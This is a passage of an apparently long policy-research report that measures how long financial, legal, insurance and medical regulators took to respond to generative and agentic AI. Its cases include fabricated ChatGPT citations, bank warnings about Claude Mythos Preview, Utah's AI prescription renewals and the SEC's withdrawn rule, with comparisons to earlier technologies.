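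A month later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, rather than just provide information. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company built it. They should understand how autonomous it is and be able to control it in real time.

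Customers may have their own AI agents, so a bank must work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has authorised it to do and whether to accept payments it orders. This part of the FCA's guidance is new, because the American documents focus on agents that firms use.

Unlike most professional regulators, the FCA can regulate some developers. A technology company whose agent gives financial advice or provides payment services may need FCA authorisation, whatever the company calls itself, and the FCA can intervene if it operates without one. Parliament sets the boundary of what the FCA regulates, and the FCA admits that agents can "blur" it (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). On 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*,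 2026).

### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

On 4 December 2023, 369 days after ChatGPT's release, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Every American insurance commissioner received the same finished text that day and could choose whether to adopt it. This is close to a natural experiment, because differences in when they adopted it can't come from the difficulty of drafting.

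Officials from 15 states helped write the bulletin, and the NAIC consulted on three versions during 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. It calls for each insurer to have a written AI programme that covers governance, notice to consumers, risk controls, outside vendors and regulators' inquiries, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*. The bulletin is advisory, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* explains that it is neither a model law nor a regulation and relies on existing statutes against unfair trade practices.

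The bulletin includes generative AI in its definitions, so it counts as recognition. But the commissioners had already adopted general AI principles in 2020, and they worried mainly that algorithms would discriminate when insurers set prices or handled claims. As with the accountants' ethics code, earlier work probably explains much of how quickly the bulletin came.

NAIC (2026) lists the adoptions up to 1 May 2026:

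| Period | Jurisdictions adopting | New | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023–March 2024 | Alaska (1 February), New Hampshire (20 February), Nevada (23 February), Connecticut (26 February), Vermont (12 March), Illinois (13 March), Rhode Island (15 March) | 7 | 7 |
| April–June 2024 | Pennsylvania (6 April), Kentucky (16 April), Maryland and Washington (22 April), District of Columbia (21 May), Nebraska (11 June) | 6 | 13 |
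| July–September 2024 | Virginia (22 July), Arkansas (31 July), Michigan (7 August), West Virginia (9 August) | 4 | 17 |
| October–December 2024 | Iowa (7 November), Oklahoma (14 November), Massachusetts (9 December), North Carolina (18 December) | 4 | 21 |
| January–March 2025 | Delaware (5 February), New Jersey (11 February), Wisconsin (18 March) | 3 | 24 |
| April–September 2025 | None | 0 | 24 |
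| October–December 2025 | Hawaii (10 December) | 1 | 25 |
| January–1 May 2026 | None | 0 | 25 |

Alaska acted 59 days after the NAIC's vote and 428 days after ChatGPT's release. For Hawaii, the lags were 737 and 1,106 days. Half of the eventual adopters had acted by 11 June 2024, just over six months after the vote.

The cumulative count of adoptions rises steeply and then flattens, partly because each adoption leaves fewer jurisdictions that could still adopt. The hazard, the chance that a jurisdiction that has not yet adopted does so in the next period, corrects for this. It was 14% in the first period, when 7 of 51 jurisdictions adopted the bulletin, and stayed between 10% and 14% in each of the next four quarters. In the following 13 months, only one of the remaining 27 jurisdictions adopted the bulletin.

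A steady hazard followed by a near stop suggests two groups of commissioners, one willing to adopt the text when it reached the top of the pile and another that saw no need for it. Four states outside the count have their own instruments:

- Texas issued a bulletin in 2020 and California in 2022, both before ChatGPT's release.
- Colorado's regulation for life insurers took effect on 13 November 2023. It is binding, and InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024) describes it as more prescriptive than the bulletin. It carries out a 2021 statute on algorithms and consumer data, so it is a poor T2 for chat models.
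- New York issued a circular letter on 11 July 2024, 589 days after ChatGPT's release.

The NAIC's list shows neither the bulletin nor a separate instrument for the remaining 22 jurisdictions. Their lags are right-censored at 1,248 days from ChatGPT's release. In April 2026 an NAIC representative said that several more states were considering similar measures (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*).

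### What supervisors ask in private

Bars and medical boards usually examine a practitioner's conduct after a complaint. Financial supervisors inspect firms routinely and can demand their records, partly because one firm's failure can hurt thousands of customers or other firms before anyone complains. This continuing contact gives them more ways to respond than most professional regulators have:

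- Examiners can ask how a firm uses AI and require it to fix what they find.
- Annual priorities tell all firms what examiners will look for next.
- Supervisory letters set out concerns for one firm or a group of similar firms.
- Formal rules bind everyone but usually require public consultation.

A supervisor may first show that it has noticed a new capability by asking about it in an examination, which outsiders rarely see. In the United States, examination findings about banks are confidential, and a bank generally can't publish them without its supervisor's permission. The federal bank agencies revised their public guidance on model risk in 2026, but by then their examiners could have been asking about language models for years.

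There is direct evidence that FINRA contacted firms privately. Ruppert writes that staff had "spoken to numerous member firms" about agents before the January 2026 post, as part of their risk monitoring. In the 2024 notice, FINRA had encouraged firms to discuss AI with the analyst assigned to monitor them. In December 2023, the press reported that SEC examiners were asking several investment advisers for details of their AI use, long before the agency told advisers not to wait for guidance.

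Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025, 342 days before the FCA published its expectations. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that British banks were already testing agents with customers, some through FCA programmes. In the US, Delaware's bulletin reminds insurers that examiners can demand documents about their AI systems, according to InsureReinsure.

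In February 2026 the FCA replaced more than 40 letters to groups of firms with annual priorities reports for each sector, according to RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA's 2026 rules affect AI and communications*. If the reports are easier to find than the letters, a researcher could mistake the change in format for a faster response to AI.

For these reasons, a financial regulator's public recognition lag is best read as an upper limit on how long it took to notice a capability. The size of the overestimate is unknown, because neither Ruppert nor the FCA gives a date for the first private conversation. It is probably largest for big banks, which examiners visit most. It also complicates comparisons between professions, because bars give some private advice through confidential ethics hotlines but don't inspect every law firm.

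The date a regulator publishes its response still matters to firms it had not contacted. FINRA oversees about 3,184 brokerage firms, and its staff had spoken to an unspecified number of them about AI agents. A firm can also learn a supervisor's expectations during an examination, when it is too late to prepare. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how their vendors should handle cybersecurity. For a small firm with no examination due, the recognition lag ends when the regulator publishes something on the subject.

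## Four case histories of what happened between release and response

The fastest responses in these cases didn't need a committee's approval or a round of public comments. A federal judge in Texas made a binding rule on chatbots 181 days after ChatGPT's release, and American officials warned bank chiefs about Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A Utah office had similar freedom when it let software renew prescriptions before medical boards had any national advice on the subject. The SEC proposed a rule early, but the rule had to go through notice and comment, and new leaders withdrew it before it took effect.

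### Fabricated citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury that he blamed on a metal serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents against that argument. ChatGPT invented several, and a colleague signed the brief that cited them.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Mata's lawyers file the brief | 91 |
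| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers tell the court they cannot find some of the cases | 105 |
| 11 April | The judge orders copies of the decisions | 132 |
| 25 April | Mata's lawyers file texts that ChatGPT had written | 146 |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits where the cases came from | 176 |
| 30 May | A judge in Texas issues the first standing order on generative AI | 181 |
| 22 June | The New York judge fines the two lawyers and their firm | 204 |

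Avianca's lawyers noticed the problem within two weeks. Mata's lawyers took another 71 days to admit it, and Judge P. Kevin Castel punished them largely for that delay. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's challenge. He found they had acted in bad faith and fined them under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind a court paper. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools.

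Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, acted before Castel ruled. Five days after Schwartz's admission, he required lawyers in his court to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked its work against a conventional legal source. The order ended both the recognition lag and the total lag for his courtroom. California's lawyers waited 1,400 days for a statute.

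Other judges followed within ten days, with different demands. Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to disclose the use of any AI, generative or not. Stephen Vaden, at the Court of International Trade, made lawyers certify that they had not revealed confidential information to an AI program. Judges acting alone can respond quickly, but lawyers with cases in several courts then have different rules to follow in each. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where more judges had to agree, proposed a certification rule in November 2023 and decided the following June not to adopt it.

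Invented citations became far more common after these orders. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of rulings on AI-generated falsehoods in court papers. By late May 2025 it held 10 rulings from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 73 from 2025. The total passed 500 that November and 1,000 in the first half of 2026.

The orders did not end the problem, but the counts can't show whether they reduced it. Far more people were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, and judges and opponents had learned to look for false citations. Most courtrooms had no standing order on AI, and many of the offenders had no lawyer and may never have read one. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and got every citation right, so the counts also don't give an error rate.

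Researchers could run a better test by comparing filings to judges who have issued an order with filings to judges in the same district who haven't, because federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random. They would have to check the citations independently, since a judge who has issued an order probably looks harder for violations.

Individual cases show that a rule alone is not enough. In November 2024 a judge in the Eastern District of Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 over invented cases, almost a year after the district had adopted a rule that lawyers must verify computer-generated content. Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case in July 2025 because she thought fines and public embarrassment were not deterring others.

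By 2026 regulators had also begun to consider what opposing lawyers should do. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) appeared on 27 May, 1,070 days after the fine in New York. The bar's ethics committee asks whether diligence and competence require a lawyer to find misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court about them. It also discusses when a lawyer with reliable information about an opponent's AI-invented material must report that opponent for discipline. The committee took comments until 10 July.

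Avianca's lawyers checked their opponent's citations in 2023 because it helped their client. Requiring lawyers to do this would probably catch more false citations, but it would shift part of the cost of careless AI use to the opposing client, who might have to pay for the hours spent checking.

### Banks and Claude Mythos Preview

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks on 7 April 2026, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Reuters reported the meeting two days later, citing anonymous sources, in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026).

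Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) partly explains the quick response. Anthropic had discussed Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials before releasing it, and many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group. The officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They invited only systemically important banks, those whose failure could threaten the wider financial system, so small banks learned of the warning from the news.

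| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | American officials meet bank chiefs | 0 |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets major banks and financial firms | 3 |
| 17 April | US agencies replace their model-risk guidance, leaving out agents | 10 |
| 29 April | Canada's regulator writes to banks and insurers about Mythos | 22 |
| 15 July | The Fed is still asking for access to Mythos | 99 |
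| July | Canada's regulator advises on generative and agentic AI | 85–115 |
| 16 September | State bank regulators' examination questions reported | 162 |
| 4 November | A US agency issues a framework for examining banks' AI | 211 |

A private meeting produces no document, so the Canadian letter sets T1 instead. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, emailed it to their technology, security and risk chiefs on 29 April. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that the public learned of the email only in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. She also notes that regulators rarely name a product.

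The email introduced a bulletin, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Banks traditionally scan for flaws periodically and install fixes on a fixed schedule. A model that can find flaws and combine them into an attack at machine speed leaves them less time to do this. OSFI therefore suggests that institutions test and install fixes faster, keep an up-to-date inventory of critical technology, and set up barriers inside their networks to contain an intruder when no fix is ready. It also warns that constant patching can cause outages. OSFI describes these as measures institutions "can consider" and ties them to guidelines on technology risk, resilience and outside suppliers that it issued between 2022 and 2024. Having those guidelines already in place probably helped it write the bulletin in three weeks.

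The Federal Reserve had warned the banks about a model it could not test itself. The CNBC report *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) found that the Fed had no access for at least three months. JPMorganChase had access from the start, and in June Anthropic extended it to more than 150 other organisations in 15 countries. On 15 July Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told senators that he had been asking for access to a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had since gained access.

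The Fed gave a general warning on the first day without access to Mythos. Access would have mattered more for giving detailed advice, such as which kinds of bank software Mythos could break into, and for finding flaws in the Fed's own systems.

### Why American agencies left agents out

Ten days after the Mythos meeting, the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses one. The OCC published the new guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and the Fed published it as SR 26-2. It covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and control models that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but promised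 a request for information "in the near future", partly about banks' use of both.

The timing was less bad than it looks, because the guidance covers models that banks use, while the warning about Mythos was about attacks on banks. The agencies had also surely begun revising the 15-year-old text before April. The exclusion is still hard to classify, because the agencies named both capabilities but declined to advise on them, so this report counts it as recognition in form only.

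Bankers had asked for a light touch. In March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026), the American Bankers Association and another trade group favoured voluntary guidance on agents. Three arguments support leaving them out of the April text:

- The technology changes too fast for a definitive text, a view that Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes to the regulators. He adds that banks must face the risks anyway.
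- The 2011 guidance suited statistical models that give the same output for the same input. Applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, according to the commentary American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.
- Banks may be better placed to choose their own uses of new technology. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reports this as the view of Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank regulator.

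The main objection comes from the same American Banker commentary, which argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but put nothing in its place. Examiners would keep asking questions, it says, so a bank could learn the standard only by failing to meet it. The agencies did leave one instruction. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a footnote telling banks to base their controls on tools outside the guidance on their own risk management and governance. Roval takes this to mean banks must write their own rules for agents.

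The commentary also notes that Congress's auditors found the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, and suggests that the new text could put banks under the same hidden pressure. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the agencies now state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Others think supervisors have become too weak. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general had pressed Congress to take the opposite approach to AI agents from the federal agencies.

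PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported on 12 June that routine bank examinations now covered AI use. By October the Fed and two other American regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The questions included whether banks used Chinese technology or used agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. So for most of 2026 the agencies were asking about agents without having published what they would consider a good answer.

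Other regulators did publish guidance. In July, OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested giving each agent its own identity, the least access it needs and short-lived credentials. It also suggested approval checkpoints for high-impact actions, logs of what agents do, and manual fallbacks in case the AI fails. In September, the umbrella group for American state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

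The OCC filled much of the gap on 4 November, 201 days after the exclusion, with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the government's new name for AI. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. It ranks each use of AI by how much harm a failure could do, how much power the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the model is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

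Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of oversight in the OCC's framework. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and must have the practical ability to step in. The framework describes what an examiner may ask banks, but the law firm stresses that it sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for them.

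The framework is evidence against the claim that agents were changing too fast for written advice. The OCC responded to rapid change by calling the text a "living document" and planning regular updates, and its staff used AI to help prepare it. The agencies might have done the same in April, although seven more months of examinations may well have taught them what to ask.

By early December 2026, the exclusion still stood, and the agencies did not appear to have issued the request for information they had announced more than 230 days earlier. The OCC had issued its framework alone, so a bank supervised by another federal agency could use it only as a hint. No binding American rule on banks' use of agents had followed.

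### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state and the company Doctronic announced the trial on 6 January. A patient with a long-term condition answers the software's questions and pays $4. If the answers raise no concern, the renewal goes to a pharmacy. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works on its own in that class.

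Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave the permission under the state's sandbox law, so the company did not first have to persuade the medical licensing board to change its standards.

The board objected to the trial on 20 April, 104 days after the announcement, and called for its suspension. The FSMB announced its workgroup on autonomous AI 29 days later and plans to report to its delegates in April 2027. Utah's agreements normally run for twelve months and can be extended, so the first trial period could end before the boards have national advice.

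Public Citizen and ten other organisations took the objections to the FSMB on 30 July. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a patient's condition may have changed, a laboratory test may be overdue, or a new drug may interact with the old one. They also expected doctors' review to become occasional rather than constant. Busy reviewers tend to approve what a machine proposes. A patient harmed by a renewal may struggle to get the records or find out who is responsible. The organisations noted that several legal scholars think such a system is probably a medical device that needs federal review.

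They also argue that a technology office should defer to the medical board on patient safety. Supporters of the trial can answer that the current system also harms people, since patients who can't get a timely appointment may run out of medicine. Renewals are more routine than new prescriptions, and a limited trial can produce evidence that a ban never would. The last point is persuasive only if someone independent collects and publishes the evidence.

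The public evidence is still thin. Before the trial, Doctronic compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. That is four mismatches, so the true mismatch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The cases were also new complaints, whereas the trial concerns repeat prescriptions. In July, Public Citizen and its allies similarly criticized the field's evidence, finding that it relied on simulations, company-written papers and internal comparisons in dissimilar settings, and that independent evidence on long-term medicines remained limited.

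The 250 reviewed renewals are a weak safeguard against rare errors. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 errors. Most might be harmless, but agreement with a doctor on the day doesn't show which ones were dangerous. Finding those would require tracking patients afterwards, including those who later went to a hospital or stopped their medicine.

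### A rule the SEC withdrew

The SEC voted three to two on 26 July 2023 to propose the rule on predictive data analytics. Work on it had started before ChatGPT's release. In August 2021, after a surge of trading through phone apps, the agency asked the public how brokers and advisers used game-like features and prompts to influence customers.

The proposal dealt with conflicts of interest. An app might learn, for example, that a certain message makes customers trade more often, which earns the broker money and costs the customers. Under the proposal, a firm would have had to:

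- identify conflicts in its use of such technology with investors
- determine whether a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's
- eliminate that conflict or neutralise its effect
- keep written policies and records

Securities law has often let firms deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. The SEC's then chair, Gary Gensler, and his allies doubted that disclosure would work when software could tailor its prompts to millions of people and change them constantly. The proposed definition covered any algorithm, model or "similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and opponents argued that this was so broad it could include a spreadsheet. One advantage of the definition was that it covered language models, which the SEC mentioned in its explanation, without depending on any one design.

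In 2024 the SEC planned to publish a revised version, but it never did. Gensler left in January 2025 after the change of president. On 12 June 2025, under Paul Atkins, the agency withdrew the proposal along with 13 others and said it would issue a new proposal if it wanted such a rule. The proposal had lasted 687 days. AI had become more capable and more widely used in that time, so a decline in the technology can't explain the withdrawal. The proposal's breadth made it easy to attack, but the change of leadership most likely explains the timing.

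The reversal shows why measuring lags to a first document can mislead. The SEC's recognition lag is still 238 days, because the proposal did address the technology. Its total lag was still running in December 2026, at more than 1,460 days. A researcher who coded the proposal as a finished response would rank the SEC first among its peers, even though advisers were still waiting for detailed AI guidance three years later. Researchers could avoid this mistake by recording whether each document is still in force on a fixed later date. That would also catch repeals, which are a greater loss than a dropped proposal because firms may have built their procedures around the old text.

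Notice and comment did not protect this rule, because a proposal binds nobody and an agency can easily drop it. To remove a final rule, the agency would usually have had to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. Delay therefore puts a rule at risk as well as postponing it, because an agency's new leaders may drop a proposal that is still open when they take over.

### What four chosen cases can prove

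One case can disprove a general claim. The Treasury meeting, for example, shows that financial officials can react to a model on the day it is announced. The order of events can also rule out a cause. Starr acted before Castel imposed the fine, so the fine can't have prompted him, though the publicity about the false cases probably did. The SEC was asking questions in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not start the SEC's work.

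These cases can't show how often regulators respond in these ways. All four are well documented because they attracted journalists, lawsuits or political fights, and a regulator that noticed a new model and did nothing would have left little to describe. The Mythos case suggests that a serious alarm speeds up a response, but testing this would require a list of alarms, including ignored ones, chosen without knowing what regulators did next. The cases are also mostly American, and Canada's bank regulator is included for contrast.

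The four cases also don't show whether faster responses are better. An early response could be useful even if the problem grew afterwards, as it did with false citations, because the problem might have grown more without it. Judging that requires a comparison with similar courts, banks or patients that had no response, and none of the four cases includes one.

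## How long professional regulators took over earlier technologies

Regulators issued their first guidance on chat models sooner than they had for most earlier tools. FINRA published a notice about social media roughly 1,200 days after Facebook opened to the public, and one about generative AI 575 days after ChatGPT's release. The slower jurisdictions have improved much less. Rhode Island took nearly fourteen years to adopt one clause about technology that the ABA had already drafted, and many states still had no confirmed AI guidance for lawyers in October 2026.

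| Technology | Start date | First official document | National guidance | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail (lawyers) | MCI Mail, September 1983 | South Carolina, January 1995 | ABA, 10 March 1999 | Delaware, 15 January 2013 |
| Cloud storage (lawyers) | Amazon S3, 14 March 2006 | Nevada, 9 February 2006 | ABA, 6 August 2012 | Delaware, 15 January 2013 |
| Telemedicine (doctors) | Teladoc's national service, 2005 | State laws, mid-1990s | FSMB model act, April 1996 | State laws, mid-1990s |
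| Social media (brokers) | Facebook opens to all, 26 September 2006 | FINRA notice, January 2010 | The same notice | FINRA communications rule, March 2012 |
| Automated advice (advisers and brokers) | Betterment, 2010 | SEC and FINRA investor alert, May 2015 | SEC staff guidance, February 2017 | None on the advice itself |
| Data analytics (auditors) | Early 2010s | IAASB discussion paper, September 2016 | AICPA guide, 2017 | AICPA evidence standard, July 2020 |

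### E-mail

The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 94-27* concerned a lawyer with a physical disability who wanted to run a law office through an online service. The bar's ethics committee found no authority that directly addressed the question and reasoned from opinions about cellular phones. It concluded that the service's operators might read the messages, so a lawyer who sent confidential information this way could breach the duty of confidentiality unless the client expressly waived it.

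Colorado's bar published an opinion on modern communications in 1992, but *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (Colorado Legal Ethics, 2017) describes the opinion's subjects as cordless phones and modems. North Carolina's bar addressed e-mail by name in 1995. It warned that a simple password was often the only protection against interception, and told lawyers to take the same precautions with e-mail as with cellular phones.

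South Carolina's committee changed its position on e-mail in June 1997. The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 97-08* says lawyers could reasonably expect privacy because e-mail had become commonplace and intercepting it was illegal. Iowa had also restricted e-mail, in August 1996, and relaxed its position the next year. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* rejected both states' early view. The two bars that moved early had to correct themselves, which supports Margan's point that part of a delay can be useful.

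The American Bar Association (ABA) agreed in March 1999 that lawyers could generally use unencrypted e-mail. At least ten jurisdictions had already addressed the question, and Colorado Legal Ethics says the opinion is important mainly because the ABA writes the Model Rules. In May 2017 the ABA revised its advice to tell lawyers that some messages might need encryption.

A bar's speed in responding to one technology is a poor predictor of its speed on the next. California was the first state to advise practising lawyers on ChatGPT, but in May 2001 its State Bar still had no opinion on e-mail. South Carolina and Iowa were early to address e-mail, but neither had confirmed AI guidance for practising lawyers in October 2026.

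The binding rule came much later. Several states passed laws under which using e-mail does not by itself destroy attorney-client privilege, according to *E-mail Privacy*. Nobody can be punished for breaching these laws, however. The ABA's 2012 amendments included a new Rule 1.6(c), which requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Maute (2014), in *Facing 21st Century Realities*, considers it arguably the most important of the changes. Delaware was the first to adopt the amendments. The rule covers e-mail and cloud storage without naming either, so using it as T2 for both is generous.

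### Cloud storage

Thirty-three days before Amazon launched S3, its cloud storage service, Nevada's ethics committee answered the main question about cloud storage, which was whether lawyers could keep client files on a server outside their exclusive control. According to LGE's *Maintaining client confidentiality when working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the committee allowed this without the client's consent if lawyers took reasonable care. In 2008 the North Carolina State Bar allowed web-based management of client files, as long as clients could not see each other's information.

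Ambrogi (2014), in *Cloud Ethics Opinions Full List*, found that nineteen states had considered lawyers' use of the cloud by May 2014, and all of them permitted it with reasonable precautions. Vincent, in *Cloud Technology*, identifies precautions common to the opinions, including consulting a security expert if the lawyer isn't one and reviewing security measures periodically. Later committees could have adopted that answer quickly. Nebraska's opinion, which the Nebraska Supreme Court hosts, nonetheless dates from 2019, thirteen years after Nevada's, and summarises other states' earlier conclusions.

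### Doctors, brokers and auditors

Telemedicine has at least two plausible start dates. In 1968 a television link connected Massachusetts General Hospital to a clinic at Boston's airport, and in 2005 Teladoc began selling remote consultations across the United States. The FSMB's model act of April 1996, which proposed a special licence for doctors treating patients in other states, came 28 years after the first date and nine years before the second.

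The model act dealt with licensing rather than care. In April 2014 the FSMB adopted a policy accepting that doctors could establish a relationship with a patient remotely, while holding them to the usual standard of care. In April 2015 Texas's medical board instead required an in-person examination in many cases before a doctor could prescribe remotely. Teladoc sued, a federal judge blocked the rule, and the legislature removed the requirement in May 2017. Measuring response time only up to the first binding rule would leave out this reversal.

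FINRA's Regulatory Notice 10-06 divided social media content into two kinds. A supervisor had to approve static material, such as a profile, before a broker published it. Live exchanges needed supervision but not advance approval, much like a talk to a group of investors. FINRA's predecessor had already applied that reasoning to internet chat rooms in 1999 and put it in a rule in 2003. The 2012 communications rule was the first binding rule written after Facebook opened, but the 2003 rule already covered part of the problem.

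Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, use software to choose and manage a customer's portfolio. Betterment, a robo-adviser, launched in 2010, and the SEC and FINRA warned investors about the limits of such tools almost five years later. FINRA published a report on firms' practices in March 2016. In February 2017, SEC staff issued advice on disclosure, compliance programmes and the questionnaires that establish what a customer needs. Advisers' existing duties applied throughout, and the SEC used them to penalise two robo-advisers in December 2018.

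Auditors have used software to search clients' ledgers since the 1960s. In the 2010s large firms began to promote tools that could examine every transaction instead of a sample, though no single release marks the change. The AICPA's 2020 standard on audit evidence recognised automated tools, and the PCAOB amended its own standards in June 2024, roughly a decade after the practice spread. The PCAOB amendments are a good T2 for data analytics at public-company audits, but a poor one for generative AI.

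### The technology-competence comment

The American Bar Association (ABA) appointed a commission in 2009 to study technology's effect on legal practice. On 6 August 2012 the ABA's delegates approved the commission's addition to the comment to its model rule on competence. The new clause extends lawyers' duty to stay up to date to include "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Each jurisdiction could then accept, alter or ignore the same clause.

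All the dates below except Rhode Island's come from LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*. They are approval dates where the list gives them, and effective dates for Arizona and Alaska. New York's is the date its state bar adopted the comment. Montana also adopted a version, but the list gives no date for it.

| Year | Jurisdictions | New | Cumulative |
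|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Delaware (15 January), Connecticut (14 June), Pennsylvania (22 October), New Mexico (1 November) | 4 | 4 |
| 2014 | Kansas (29 January), Idaho (17 March), Arkansas (26 June), North Carolina (25 July), Wyoming (5 August), West Virginia (29 September) | 6 | 10 |
| 2015 | Arizona (1 January), Ohio (14 February), Minnesota (24 February), Utah (3 March), Massachusetts (27 March), New York (28 March), Illinois and Iowa (15 October), New Hampshire (10 November), North Dakota (9 December), Virginia (17 December) | 11 | 21 |
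| 2016 | Colorado (6 April), Washington (2 June), Wisconsin (21 July), Oklahoma (19 September), Florida (29 September) | 5 | 26 |
| 2017 | Tennessee (6 March), Nebraska (28 June), Indiana (31 July), Missouri (26 September), Alaska (15 October), Kentucky (15 November) | 6 | 32 |
| 2018 | Louisiana (11 April), Vermont (9 October) | 2 | 34 |
| 2019 | Texas (26 February), Michigan (18 September), South Carolina (27 November) | 3 | 37 |
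| 2020 | None | 0 | 37 |
| 2021 | California (18 February), Hawaii (18 August) | 2 | 39 |
| 2022–2024 | None | 0 | 39 |
| 2025 | District of Columbia (7 April), Puerto Rico (17 June) | 2 | 41 |
| 2026 | Rhode Island (17 June) | 1 | 42 |

Delaware took 162 days. Florida, the 26th adopter in the table, took 1,515 days, and Rhode Island took 5,063. Nine states remain: Alabama, Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon and South Dakota.

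Lawyers could still have the duty where adoption came late. California's bar cited the ABA comment in a 2015 opinion on electronic evidence, more than five years before the state adopted the comment. New Jersey has never adopted it but was among the first states to publish AI guidelines. Five of the nine holdouts have AI guidance for lawyers, about the same proportion as among the adopters.

Like Colorado's comments on AI, the ABA's comment does not supply a T2 when a state adopts it. Puerto Rico put the duty of technology competence in a separate rule, 1.19, while every state that adopted the duty earlier had put it in a comment, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Puerto Rico Adopts Duty of Technology Competence With Rule That Goes Farther* (2025).

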